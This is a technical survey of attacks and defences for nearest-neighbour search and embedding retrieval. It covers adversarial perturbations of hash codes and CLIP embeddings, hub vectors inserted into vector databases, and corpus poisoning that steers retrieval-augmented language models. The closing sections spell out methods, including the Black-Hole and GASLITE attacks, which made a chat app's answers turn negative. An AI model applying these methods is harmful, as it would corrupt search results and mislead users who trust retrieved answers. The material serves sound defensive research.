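*Learning to Hash Robustly, Guaranteed* (Andoni and Beaglehole, 2021) fits an LSH index to its dataset while keeping the worst-case guarantee for a fixed query. The index is a collection of trees over bit strings. Each node splits its strings by the bit at a chosen position, and splitting stops when only a few strings are left. A query follows its own bits down a tree and finds its neighbour if both reach the same leaf.

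A standard tree picks every position with equal probability, which wastes splits on positions where almost all the strings agree, such as the corner pixels of handwritten digits. But a tree that always used the few most informative positions would be easy to defeat, because a query that differed from its neighbour in those positions would always miss that neighbour. The builder therefore optimizes the probabilities for the worst possible query.

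It finds them by simulating a game at each node:

1. The hash player starts with equal probabilities for all positions.
2. The query player picks the stored string and the query within distance r of it that are most likely to be separated.
3. The hash player shifts probability towards positions that would have kept this pair together in a small bucket.
4. The two repeat this for many rounds, and the node draws its position from the resulting probabilities.

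Step 2 is quick despite the enormous number of possible queries, because sorting the positions is enough to find the worst query for a given string. Each position where the query and neighbour agree adds a known amount to the estimated chance of success, so the worst query flips the r positions that add the most.

The resulting tree succeeds on any fixed query with probability at least about n^(−rho), so the builder can use about n^rho trees, as in ordinary LSH. Here rho is at most about 1/c, the exponent for ordinary bit sampling, and can be lower on favourable data.

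The exact bound subtracts an error of 2 × epsilon × d, where epsilon is how far the game's computed solution is from the best one. With a million strings of 768 bits and c = 2, the guaranteed probability is 0.001 before this subtraction. By the paper's formula, keeping half of that probability would take about 600 trillion rounds at each node, but Andoni and Beaglehole ran at most 3,000. They note that the builder can stop earlier and use a guarantee computed from the data, but their experiments measure success rates directly.

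| Dataset | Queries measured | Success per tree, equal probabilities | Success per tree, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 MNIST digits | worst single query | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 624 small ImageNet pictures | worst 10% | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| All of MNIST | worst 10% | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 100,000 ImageNet pictures | worst 10% | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The gains of 1.8 and 2.1 times that the paper highlights come from the two small subsets. Andoni and Beaglehole expected larger gains on larger datasets but measured smaller ones. To save time, they fitted only the lower parts of the trees on the large datasets, so fitting the whole trees might do better. The fitted trees were also faster, cutting the average query time on all of MNIST from 0.78 to 0.52 milliseconds. The "worst" query in the first row is the worst of 75,000 random ones, and someone searching for a bad query could probably find a worse one.

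The trees' guarantee, like that of ordinary LSH, covers only queries fixed in advance, so it doesn't protect against an adaptive attacker. Since each node reads a single bit, an attack like the one by Kapralov and colleagues may well work here too. An attacker who knows the data and the code can compute which positions the trees are likely to use. However, the trees have a known failure probability for each fixed query, so a service could use them inside the robust methods that combine many copies of an index.

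### Comparing the robust methods on one index

For a million 768-bit vectors under Hamming distance, with c = 2 and rho = 1/3, an ordinary LSH index has n^rho = 100 tables and 100 million pointers. A query takes about 100 steps, each a single distance computation. The table below applies the published formulas for the robust methods to this index, leaving out all constants and logarithmic factors, which are large for some methods.

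| Method | Copies, Q = 10,000 | Pointers (billions) | Copies, Q = 1,000,000 | Pointers (billions) | Steps per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSH, fixed queries only | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Fresh copy for each query | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| d copies, for-all guarantee | 768 | 77 | 768 | 77 | 100 |
| Private voting, s = 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Private voting, s = 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
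| Groups | 100 | 1.6 | 1,000 | 16 | 4,000 |
| Rings | 100 | 190 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Fair search | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 + D |
| Exact scan | none | none | none | none | 1,000,000 |

Here s is the largest number of stored points within cr of any query, and D is the number within cr divided by the number within r. The group method needs so few pointers because it copies many small indexes. The vectors take 96 MB. At four bytes per pointer, the ordinary index takes 0.4 GB, d copies take about 300 GB, and a fresh copy for each of a million queries takes 400 TB.

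The choice between private voting and d copies depends on the expected number of queries, Q. With s = 1, both need the same number of copies when sqrt(Q) = d, or about 590,000 queries for d = 768. Voting uses less memory than d copies below that number of queries and more above it. The guarantee for d copies also holds for any number of queries.

Voting loses this advantage on crowded data. With s = 100, it needs fewer copies than the fresh-copy method only above 10,000 queries, and fewer than d copies only below about 60, so it never needs the fewest of the three. Voting can need the fewest copies at some value of Q only if s is below sqrt(d), or about 28.

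The group method uses less memory than d copies up to about 23 million queries, but takes 40 times as many steps. The ring method is a poor choice at c = 2 because it needs more memory and more steps than d copies beyond about 1,600 queries.

#### What the constants change

The methods rank quite differently when the constants from the proofs are included. About 1,050 copies are enough for the for-all guarantee, close to the 768 in the table. For the group method, however, the formula for private yes-or-no answers gives about 3 billion copies for a million queries, with delta at one in a billion. Using a fresh copy for each query would require far fewer.

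Fair search keeps its advantage. For a million queries, it needs about 4,100 tables instead of 100, and these take up roughly 17 GB. It can still be slow when D is large.

There is little evidence from working systems. Andoni and colleagues prove theorems about fair search, groups and rings, but report no experiments. Kapralov and colleagues tested their two low-memory defences only on random strings, and Pham and Pagh tested the speed of covering LSH without an attacker. These tests don't show how a robust index with a million vectors would perform against an adaptive attacker.

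### When an exact scan is the better choice

An exact scan has no hidden random choices for an attacker to learn, so it answers every query correctly, including adversarial ones. Feng and colleagues similarly note that exact deterministic regression withstands adaptive inputs automatically. A scan also needs no secret seed or query limit. Users can add items after seeing earlier answers, and the running time hardly depends on the query.

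A scan is faster than you might expect from the million steps in the table. Each step compares only 768 bits, or twelve 64-bit machine words, and the scan reads memory sequentially. At 20 GB per second, reading all 96 MB takes about 5 milliseconds, and several queries can share one pass. With 32-bit numbers instead of bits, the vectors take up about 3 GB and a pass takes about 150 milliseconds. A pass over a billion bit vectors takes about 5 seconds on one machine.

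For a collection of around a million items, a scan is often the sensible way to prevent false negatives, especially if a missed match matters a lot and the service handles at most a few hundred queries per second. The d-copy index would use about 3,000 times as much memory as the bit vectors to save a few milliseconds. Robust indexes would be most useful with billions of items or very heavy traffic, where a scan is too slow, but their memory use also grows with the collection. For a billion vectors, one ordinary index with rho = 1/3 has a trillion pointers before any copying.

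A time limit on covering LSH would bring back false negatives, unless the service switches to a scan when the limit runs out. Every answer then stays correct, and no query takes much longer than the limit plus one scan. The same should work for fair search, provided the scan also returns a random point within r. The answers then look the same whichever method produced them, so they still reveal nothing about the tables. An attacker could still force many scans, and could measure response times to see which queries caused them.

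### Known lower bounds

No one has proved that the gap Beimel and colleagues describe for other problems also exists in near-neighbour search. The strongest results in related areas are about sketches, which keep only a short summary of the data. A linear sketch stores a few weighted sums of a long vector and updates them as the vector's entries change. If the inputs are fixed in advance, such a sketch can estimate the vector's length from a single counter of about log n bits. But Woodruff and Zhou describe a proof that, against an adaptive attacker, any linear sketch needs memory that grows like a power of n.

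This does not carry over to an index, because an index stores all the vectors and can always answer correctly by scanning them. A lower bound for near-neighbour search would have to show that adaptive queries force an index to use more time or memory than fixed queries do.

Wei's index guarantees correctness without the factor of d in memory, but its time bound does not cover adaptive queries. It remains open whether an index can guarantee both correctness and speed against an adaptive attacker while using close to the ordinary amount of memory and time.

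## Experiments in which small input changes move embeddings and learned hash codes

Neither an exact scan nor an index with a for-all guarantee protects against an attacker who alters a photo so that the network produces a different vector, because both return the neighbours of that wrong vector.

Most experiments on this problem change the query but not the database. The attacks are usually white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights.

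### Learned hash codes

Learned hashing, or deep hashing, trains a network f with k outputs, where k is usually between 16 and 64. The code of an image x is sign(f(x)), a string of k values that are each +1 or −1. The training images have labels such as "dog" or "beach", and the network learns to produce codes that are a small Hamming distance apart for images with the same label. A search then ranks the stored images by the Hamming distance between their codes and the query's code.

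Other systems compute an embedding and then convert it to bits. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes DinoHash, which is meant to trace where a picture came from. DinoHash takes an embedding of 768 numbers from the image network DINOv2, reduces it to 96 numbers and keeps only their signs. Two pictures count as the same if enough of the 96 bits agree. Singhi and colleagues treat the bits of unrelated pictures as coin flips. On that assumption, a threshold of 72 matching bits would produce a false match about once in 2 million unrelated pairs. At that threshold, an attacker who wanted to hide a copy would have to flip at least 25 bits.

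### How many bits a moved embedding flips

Suppose a system takes m bits from an embedding by random projection, as in Charikar's method, and an attacker turns the embedding by an angle phi. Each bit flips with probability phi/pi, and expected values add up, so the expected number of flipped bits is

m × phi/pi.

With 96 bits, a turn of 30 degrees flips 96 × 30/180 = 16 bits on average. Flipping 25 bits takes a turn of about 47 degrees.

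This average holds only if the turn is independent of the projections. An attacker who knows the projections can target the bits that are easiest to flip. If a bit comes from the random vector a, its margin is |a · u| / |a|, the distance from the embedding u to the hyperplane at which the bit changes. The embedding must move at least this far to flip the bit, and moving slightly farther straight towards the hyperplane is enough. If the network has Lipschitz constant K, the input must therefore change by at least the margin divided by K to flip the bit.

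For an embedding of length 1 in 768 dimensions, half of the margins are below about 0.024. Random projections in this many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so flipping several bits means moving the embedding by roughly the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For the 16 bits with the smallest margins, this distance is about 0.018, or a turn of 1 degree instead of 30. For the 25 bits with the smallest margins, the turn is about 2 degrees instead of 47. DinoHash uses fixed coordinates instead of random projections, so these figures are only a rough guide to it.

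Learned hash networks have wider margins, because their training pushes each output towards +1 or −1. In the experiments, small pixel changes still moved outputs across those margins.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker starts with an image x and looks for an altered image x′ in which no pixel value has changed by more than a budget epsilon. The usual budget in hashing experiments is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps on a normal screen. There are two possible aims:

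- An untargeted attack moves the code of x′ as far as possible from the code of x, so that the search returns unrelated images.
- A targeted attack moves the code of x′ as close as possible to a chosen code t, so that the search returns images of the attacker's choice. This creates a false match.

For codes made of +1 and −1, the Hamming distance between b and b′ is (k − b · b′)/2, so the attacker only has to lower or raise a dot product. However, a gradient attack needs to know whether each small step helps, and the sign function hides this. If an output falls from 0.3 to 0.2, its sign is still +1. Attackers therefore replace the sign with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. In this example it falls from 0.29 to 0.20, so the attacker can see that the step helped. With b as the code of the original image, the two problems become:

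- untargeted: minimise b · tanh(f(x′));
- targeted: maximise t · tanh(f(x′)).

In both cases x′ must stay within the budget. The attacker uses the smooth function only to find x′, and the system under attack still uses the real signs.

### Attacks on learned hash codes

*Adversarial Examples for Hamming Space Search* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, published online in 2018) introduced the first attack of this kind, an untargeted one that became known as HAG. *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a targeted version.

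Bai and colleagues built their target code from several pictures of the same kind of thing, such as cats, by taking the majority value of each bit across the pictures' codes. Copying the code of a single cat picture is risky because that picture may be unusual. The majority code has the smallest possible total distance to the codes it was built from, because each bit adds to the total separately.

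These experiments measure success by mean average precision (MAP). An image counts as relevant if it shares a label with the query. For each query, the evaluator goes down the ranked results, calculates the share of results so far that are relevant each time a relevant image appears, and averages those shares. If the only relevant images are in first and third place, the average is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 83%. MAP is the mean of these averages over all queries. Targeted attacks are measured by t-MAP, which instead counts images as relevant if they have the attacker's chosen label.

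On ImageNet with 64-bit codes, the attack by Bai and colleagues raised t-MAP, which measures retrieval of the attacker's target class, from 2.0% to 82.1%. The average change was about two brightness steps. Random noise with the same budget gave 2.1%, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Unaltered queries retrieved their own class with a MAP of 70.1%, lower than the altered images achieved for the target class. This is probably because the majority code lies in the middle of the target class, while unaltered queries can lie near the edge of theirs.

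The attack also worked for classes that the hashing network had not seen in training, though less well, with a t-MAP of 52.2% for 64-bit codes. When judged as an untargeted attack, it reduced the MAP for the original class from 70.1% to 1.7%, while HAG reduced it to 2.3%.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval*, built a stronger untargeted attack that pushes the query's hash code away from a code that represents all the relevant images and also takes the irrelevant ones into account. On the photo collection NUS-WIDE, it reduced MAP to 11.9% with 32-bit codes. Searching with the ideal code for this attack gave 11.8%, so the limit on pixel changes barely constrained the attacker.

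*DiffHash* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The attack edits the model's compressed version of the image instead of the pixels, guided by a text description of the target.

| Attack | Images and code length | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | ImageNet, 64 bits | t-MAP | 2.0 | 82.1 |
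| Bai and colleagues | UCF-101 videos, 64 bits | t-MAP | 1.9 | 67.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | FLICKR-25K, 32 bits | MAP | 82.3 | 14.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues | NUS-WIDE, 32 bits | MAP | 77.5 | 11.9 |
| Yuan and colleagues | MS-COCO, 32 bits | MAP | 57.4 | 11.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | NUS-WIDE, 32 bits | t-MAP | 26.7 | 80.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | MS-COCO, 32 bits | t-MAP | 21.7 | 59.4 |

The stated perturbation limit is about 8/255 in all of these experiments. But the algorithm in Liu and colleagues' paper does not clip the image to that limit, so their attack may have been allowed larger changes than the others.

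Rankings of the attacks are less reliable than the overall pattern. On NUS-WIDE with 32 bits, the targeted attack by Bai and colleagues has a t-MAP of 85.7% in their own paper, 70.9% in tests by Yuan and colleagues and 36.1% in tests by Liu and colleagues. The networks and queries differ, which may explain part of the gap. But in one comparison by Liu and colleagues, the attack scored 54.2%, below the 62.0% for unaltered images, so it probably wasn't running at full strength.

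### Attacks on image-text embeddings

Experiments on CLIP suggest that full embeddings are no harder to move than hash codes, which are a coarser output. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map pictures and captions into the same space, so nearest-neighbour search can find the caption for a picture.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that when pictures from the photo collection Flickr30k were used to search for their own captions, recall at 1 fell from 86.0% for unaltered pictures to below 1% under attack. Recall at 1 here means the share of pictures whose top result is a correct caption, not the index's agreement with an exact search.

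*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) shows that when different media share an embedding space, an attacker can alter an image or a sound so that its embedding is close to that of any chosen input in another medium, such as a sentence. The attacker doesn't need to know how the embedding will be used. The same altered inputs misled image generation, text generation, classification and audio search, because all of these tasks relied on the same embeddings.

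Attackers can change captions as well as images. Changes to words can't be measured in brightness steps, so *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) limits the number of words the attacker may replace. This limit is a weaker guarantee that people won't notice the change than a limit on pixel brightness, since replacing a single word can change a sentence's meaning.

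### Attackers without the network's weights

An attacker who lacks the target model's weights can compute the altered image on a different network and hope that it also fools the target. For image-text search, *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) prepares both images and captions on a substitute model before submitting them to the target. Such attacks can transfer because networks trained for similar tasks often react to similar changes, but they are far less dependable than white-box attacks.

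Yang and colleagues reported that HAG's changes transferred between hashing networks, and they combined changes from different networks to attack unknown networks. *Adversarial Attack on Deep Cross-Modal Hamming Retrieval* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) extended black-box attacks to hash codes shared by images and text.

Liu and colleagues compared how well targeted attacks transfer to five other networks. Unaltered images had a t-MAP of 7% to 9%. The attack by Bai and colleagues reached only 11% to 12%, while DiffHash reached 61% to 67%. Given the doubts about how Liu and colleagues ran the older attacks, the true gap may be smaller, but DiffHash's scores are high enough to show that secret weights are a poor defence. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* also describes a successful black-box attack on Titan, Amazon's private commercial embedding model.

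Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, compared white-box and black-box attacks on eight networks that detect copies of known pictures, including DINOHash and Apple's NeuralHash. An attack succeeded if the altered copy no longer matched the original. White-box attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on average, and black-box attacks 20.6%. Black-box success rates ranged from 0% for two of the networks to 73.1% for SSCD.

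Sun and colleagues used very large budgets, limiting the Euclidean length of the whole change to 40, 90 or 180. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and images are the common size of 224 × 224, changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of about 12. The smallest budget is about three times that. They also report that image quality drops sharply as the budget grows. The 98.6% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of changes that nobody would notice.

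### Adversarial training for hashing networks

The main reply to these attacks is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images as well as ordinary ones. *CgAT* (2022) uses the following objective:

minimise over the network's weights: ordinary loss + lambda × (largest code error within the budget).

The training loss has two terms. The first is the ordinary loss, which rewards good codes for unaltered images. The second measures how far an attacked image's code is from a representative code for the image's labels. Training alternates between attacking images and adjusting the weights to bring their codes back towards the representative ones. This is slower than ordinary training because the program must attack each image again every time it uses it.

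The table shows MAP for 32-bit codes, with a budget of 8/255 in both training and testing. The older attack is SDHA, an untargeted attack from 2021, and the stronger one is the attack that *CgAT* uses in training.

| Images | Training | Unaltered | Older attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | ordinary | 84.0 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| FLICKR-25K | adversarial | 77.1 | 53.4 | 37.9 |
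| NUS-WIDE | ordinary | 82.2 | 17.8 | 9.9 |
| NUS-WIDE | adversarial | 72.1 | 64.2 | 54.4 |
| MS-COCO | ordinary | 60.5 | 10.1 | 8.9 |
| MS-COCO | adversarial | 54.1 | 40.4 | 34.2 |

On NUS-WIDE, adversarial training lowers the score by 10 points on unmodified queries and raises it by 44 under the stronger attack. The average score over all queries improves only if more than about 19% of them are attacks. Adversarial training would be a poor choice for an ordinary photo search, where attacks are rare and mostly harm the attacker's own results. It could be worthwhile for a filter, where one missed picture may matter more than many slightly worse rankings.

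Yuan and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their own version. Averaged over four code lengths on NUS-WIDE, MAP under their attack rose from 11.9% to about 50%, while MAP on unaltered images fell from 77.5% to 60.8%. That loss of about 17 points is larger than the slight decrease they describe. Raising lambda generally increases robustness but lowers MAP on unaltered images further, and in *CgAT* too large a value made both scores worse.

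#### How the defences fared against later attacks

The first adversarial training method for hashing, called ATRDH, appeared in 2021. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (2023) tested it with a new attack on several kinds of hashing network. These are the MAP scores for three of them on NUS-WIDE, again with 32 bits and a budget of 8/255:

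| Hashing network | Unaltered, no defence | Unaltered, ATRDH | New attack, no defence | Best earlier attack, ATRDH | New attack, ATRDH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPSH | 82.2 | 70.4 | 10.6 | 42.8 | 37.4 |
| DCH | 77.4 | 70.5 | 15.0 | 29.5 | 21.7 |
| CSQ | 80.1 | 75.5 | 6.9 | 18.3 | 14.8 |

The defence kept much of its benefit for DPSH. For DCH, it lowered the score on unaltered images by 6.9 points and raised the score under the new attack by only 6.6. The defended DCH network scored 46.3% under SDHA, which would have made it seem fairly safe if SDHA had been the only test. A score under attack is only an upper limit on a network's robustness, because a better attack could lower it.

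Later training methods protected the difficult networks better but lowered retrieval accuracy on unaltered images. With CSQ on the same image collection, the method by Yuan and colleagues raised MAP under their own attack from 5.9% to 41.0% but reduced it on unaltered images from 80.7% to 66.8%. *CgAT* reports a MAP of at least 46.3% for CSQ under attack, with less loss on unaltered images, but it tested that network only with older attacks. Liu and colleagues did not try DiffHash against adversarially trained networks, so it is unclear whether these defences would resist a change that doesn't start from individual pixels.

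DinoHash was trained adversarially. Singhi and colleagues write that this alone makes it extremely difficult to hide or forge a match, even for an attacker with full access to the weights. Sun and colleagues ran white-box attacks on a version that Singhi and two others had published separately, and every attack succeeded, even at the smallest perturbation budget. This disproves the claim as Singhi and colleagues worded it, but the claim could still hold for subtle changes, because changes at that budget may well be visible. Black-box attacks on the same network succeeded 15.6% of the time.

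### Robust fine-tuning of image-text encoders

Training CLIP from scratch takes a lot of compute, so researchers fine-tune the trained network on attacked images instead. The first well-known method, TeCoA, trains the image encoder to match attacked images with the right class names. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) notes that TeCoA makes the encoder much more robust but works poorly on kinds of images outside the fine-tuning data.

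A method called FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (2024), does without labels. It asks the new encoder f to give each attacked picture x′ the embedding that the original encoder f0 gave the unaltered picture x:

minimise over the weights of f: the largest value of |f(x′) − f0(x)|² within the budget.

This objective suits similarity search because it trains the encoder to keep its vectors close to the original ones. Replacing an encoder normally means recomputing every stored embedding, but with FARE the old ones might remain usable. Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. *Robust CLIP* offers versions trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and the version with the smaller budget loses less performance on unaltered images.

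The embeddings still move enough to affect search. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, FARE reduced recall at 1 on unaltered Flickr30k pictures from 86.0% to 78.3%, so the share of pictures with a wrong top caption rose by more than half.

Newer methods have improved the trade-off without removing it. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes the image encoders of CLIP and two similar models, CoCa and SigLIP, and reports better recall than earlier fine-tuning methods on both unaltered and attacked inputs. For SigLIP on MS-COCO, the top result was a correct caption for 37.9% of attacked pictures, and recall at 1 under attack was 26.9% when searching from caption to picture. These scores beat the strongest earlier methods by 3.0 and 2.6 points, but most of the top results were still wrong.

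Because fine-tuning only the image encoder leaves the text encoder unchanged, *Robustness in Both Domains* applies an objective like FARE's to text, so that small changes to a sentence move its embedding less. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) extends adversarial training to encoders that handle six kinds of input.

Another option is to clean the input and leave the encoder unchanged. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) use a generative model to rebuild each input several times, which tends to remove the attacker's changes, and then combine the results. On ImageBind, an encoder for several media, this reduced the success of cross-media attacks to nearly zero and improved the matching of unaltered inputs. The operator can keep the existing embeddings but has to run the generative model on every query.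 A white-box attacker who knows that model can include it in the gradient calculation to look for changes that survive rebuilding, so the defence needs testing against such an attacker before anyone relies on it.

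## Experiments with inserted items that attract many queries

Altering a query spoils only one search, but someone who can add items to the collection can spoil thousands by inserting hubs, which are vectors among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries.

Most collections already contain some hubs. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) searched 5,000 photos with 25,000 captions. Each photo was the top result for five captions on average, and the most popular photo was the top result for 102. When the researchers added a single slightly altered photo, it became the top result for more than 21,000 captions.

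An attacker who uploads a photo or text has to find one that the service's network maps to a suitable vector, while one who can write directly to the database can choose any vector and attach any text or picture to it.

### Why central vectors become hubs

Suppose the query x and the stored vectors are independent draws from one distribution with mean mu and total variance sigma² (the sum of the variances of all coordinates). The mean squared distance from x to the centre mu is sigma². For a stored vector y, it is

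E|x − y|² = E|x − mu|² + E|y − mu|² = 2 × sigma²,

because the cross term averages to zero. A vector placed at the centre is therefore closer to the query than a typical stored vector is, by a factor of about 1.41.

The central vector is a query's nearest neighbour only if it is closer to the query than even the closest stored vector. Whether it is depends on the number of dimensions. With 768 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, a typical query has a squared distance of 768 to the centre and 1,536 on average to a stored vector, with a standard deviation of about 68. A stored vector would have to be 11 standard deviations closer than average to be nearer than the centre. In ten dimensions, 1.3 standard deviations would be enough, and many vectors in a large collection are that close.

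*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result for normally distributed vectors. With enough dimensions, the collection's centre is likely to be the nearest neighbour of a given vector, and the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. By the paper's formula, about 510 equally varying dimensions are enough for this to hold with 99% probability in a collection of a million vectors.

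Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others and form groups by topic, so the centre of the whole collection may be far from every group. On real text embeddings, the overall centre's advantage as a nearest neighbour faded as the collection grew from 100 to 100,000 vectors. When Li and colleagues split the collection into clusters of about 100 vectors, the cluster centres kept this advantage at every collection size. They were the nearest neighbours of more than 84% of vectors by Euclidean distance and more than 74% by cosine similarity.

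#### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity ignores length, so the attacker scales c, the average of the unit-length embeddings, to length 1. The resulting central direction helps the attacker only if the embeddings tend to point the same way. Two random embeddings have an average cosine similarity of |c|², while a random embedding and the central direction have an average of |c|. Both values are close to zero when the embeddings' directions are evenly spread.

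This agrees with an experiment in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), which measured how lopsided the neighbour counts were in random, normally distributed data. As the number of dimensions grew, the skewness rose from about 0 to 11.6. When the vectors were scaled to length 1, it reached only 0.37.

Trained networks do not spread their embeddings evenly. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.219 between random captions in ImageBind. The formula predicts a cosine of 0.47 between a caption and the captions' central direction, and they measured 0.454. The average cosine between a photo and its own caption was 0.311. An image whose embedding lies at the centre of the captions would therefore often be closer to a caption than the matching photo is.

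### Vectors written directly into the database

Li and colleagues call their method the Black-Hole Attack. The attacker divides a set of embeddings into clusters, computes each cluster's centre and inserts several vectors very close to it. Few stored vectors lie near these centres, so the inserted ones have little competition. The study considers four levels of access:

- **Full export:** the attacker can copy all the stored vectors.
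- **Partial export:** the attacker can copy only some of them.
- **Surrogate queries:** the attacker cannot read the database but knows which embedding model it uses, and runs publicly available queries through that model.
- **Poisoned dataset:** the attacker adds vectors to a public dataset that comes with ready-made embeddings, and waits for others to import it.

At the first three levels, the attacker also needs a way to write vectors into the target database.

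An attacker who could export the full collection and insert vectors equal to about 1% of its size gained about 30% of the top-10 results by placing them all at the overall centre, and roughly 80% by spreading them over more than 3,000 cluster centres. However, the higher figure fits only HotpotQA, a collection of encyclopedia passages. With exact search and three embedding models, the attacker's share was 68% to 77% on HotpotQA, 47% to 58% on Natural Questions and 30% to 55% on MS MARCO. The share of queries with at least one inserted vector in their top ten ranged from 46% to 94.4%.

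Inserting 1% still takes many vectors, about 52,000 for HotpotQA's 5.2 million passages. When the attacker inserted a tenth as many, its share fell from 77% to 41% on HotpotQA and from 55% to 15% on MS MARCO.

The type of index made little difference. This table shows the attacker's share of the top-10 results for Contriever embeddings, in per cent:

| Collection | Exact search | Graph (HNSW) | Clusters | Clusters with short codes |
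|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77 | 81 | 80 | 75 |
| MS MARCO | 55 | 58 | 57 | 55 |
| Natural Questions | 53 | 55 | 54 | 52 |

The graph index returned slightly more inserted vectors than exact search in all nine combinations of model and collection. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) found that graph searches visit many hubs early on, which may explain this. An LSH index with a for-all guarantee would not help either, because the inserted vectors are the query's true nearest neighbours.

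#### Attacks with less access

Li and colleagues write that exporting 10% of the vectors gives more than half the effect of a full export. That is true for HotpotQA (62% of the top-10 results, versus 77% with a full export) and just about true for Natural Questions (26% versus 52%). On MS MARCO, the attacker kept only about a third of the effect (19% versus 55%).

Centres computed from surrogate queries often worked better than centres computed from the database's own vectors. They gave the attacker 93% of the top-10 results on HotpotQA and 81% on Natural Questions. Questions tend to resemble each other in form, so their embeddings lie in similar regions across datasets, somewhat apart from the documents. Centres computed from surrogate queries are therefore closer to new questions than centres computed from documents. The attacker's share exceeded 30% on 10 of 14 datasets. In the other four,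 queries and documents had very similar embeddings, so genuine documents were also close to the queries.

The method also worked on a collection of 138 million documents, where the attacker captured 82% of the top-10 results using surrogate queries and 64% using a full export. The attacker captured 71% to 76% on three public datasets with ready-made embeddings, but only 11% to 26% on three older kinds of vectors with 96 to 128 dimensions.

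Li and colleagues also tested the attack on a retrieval-augmented generation system, which answers questions by giving retrieved passages to a language model. The attack reduced the system's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on a harder set of questions.

#### Recomputing the embeddings

Direct insertion fails if the service computes every embedding itself. A service that imports ready-made vectors could recompute some of them from the attached text and compare the results. If 1% of the records are forged, checking 500 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one forgery. The service would need the same version of the model that produced the vectors, because even a minor update changes them considerably.

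Li and colleagues consider re-embedding a whole collection with a new model, which removes the inserted vectors, but call the cost prohibitive for frequent use. They estimate that re-embedding 138 million documents with OpenAI's models would cost $166 to $1,079. That seems affordable as a single check on an imported dataset, though they do not discuss spot checks.

Recomputing the embeddings would not expose a text whose true embedding is a hub.

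### Crafted text

In a text attack, the attacker uses the gradient to predict which replacement words or word fragments would help, then tries the most promising ones and keeps the best, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. To attract many queries at once, the attacker needs only one target, the average of the query vectors, because a passage's average dot product with the queries equals its dot product with that average. To insert several passages, the attacker clusters the queries and writes one passage for each cluster.

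Zhong, Huang and colleagues introduced this attack, known as corpus poisoning, for search with text embeddings in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023). They used training questions to craft passages of 50 tokens (words or word fragments), and counted a new question as reached if at least one of these passages appeared in its top 20 results. On Natural Questions, with 2.6 million stored passages, one crafted passage reached 84% of questions with Contriever, but at most 1% with the other four models. Fifty passages reached between 19% and 99%, depending on the model, and 500 reached at least half the questions on every model.

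The same 50 passages also worked on other collections. Contriever returned at least one of them for 94% of questions about finance. On a different model, they succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. BM25, a standard keyword search method, never returned any of them.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, developed a stronger attack and tested it on nine models and the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. Each inserted passage starts with the attacker's message, followed by 100 crafted tokens. The attacker knows the model's weights but not the stored passages. Success depended on how much the attacker knew about the queries:

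- For a single known query, one passage was the top result every time on all nine models.
- For queries about one concept, such as Harry Potter, the attacker knew half of them. Ten passages reached the top ten for more than half of the other queries on six models.
- For queries on all kinds of subjects, the attacker knew 25,000 examples. One passage had no success, while 100 passages reached 5% to 20% of new queries on most models.

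Ben-Tov and Sharif also inserted the ideal target vectors directly, without finding text that produces them. In the attacks on a concept, the crafted text achieved most of these vectors' success on every model, so having to insert text rather than vectors limited the attacker only slightly.

Models that compare vectors by dot product, such as Contriever, were easier to attack. Doubling a vector's length doubles its dot product with every query, and the crafted passages had unusually long vectors. Cosine similarity removes this advantage because it ignores length. Among models that use it, those with embeddings more concentrated around one direction also tended to be easier to attack, as expected from the argument about central directions.

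The attack also worked in OpenWebUI, a chat application. The researchers loaded it with the Harry Potter books and ten passages they had crafted earlier from MS MARCO queries. For 65% of 20 new questions, the three passages given to the language model included a crafted one, and 35% of the answers turned negative about Harry Potter. Without the crafted tokens, the attacker's message reached the model for only 5% of the questions and changed no answers.

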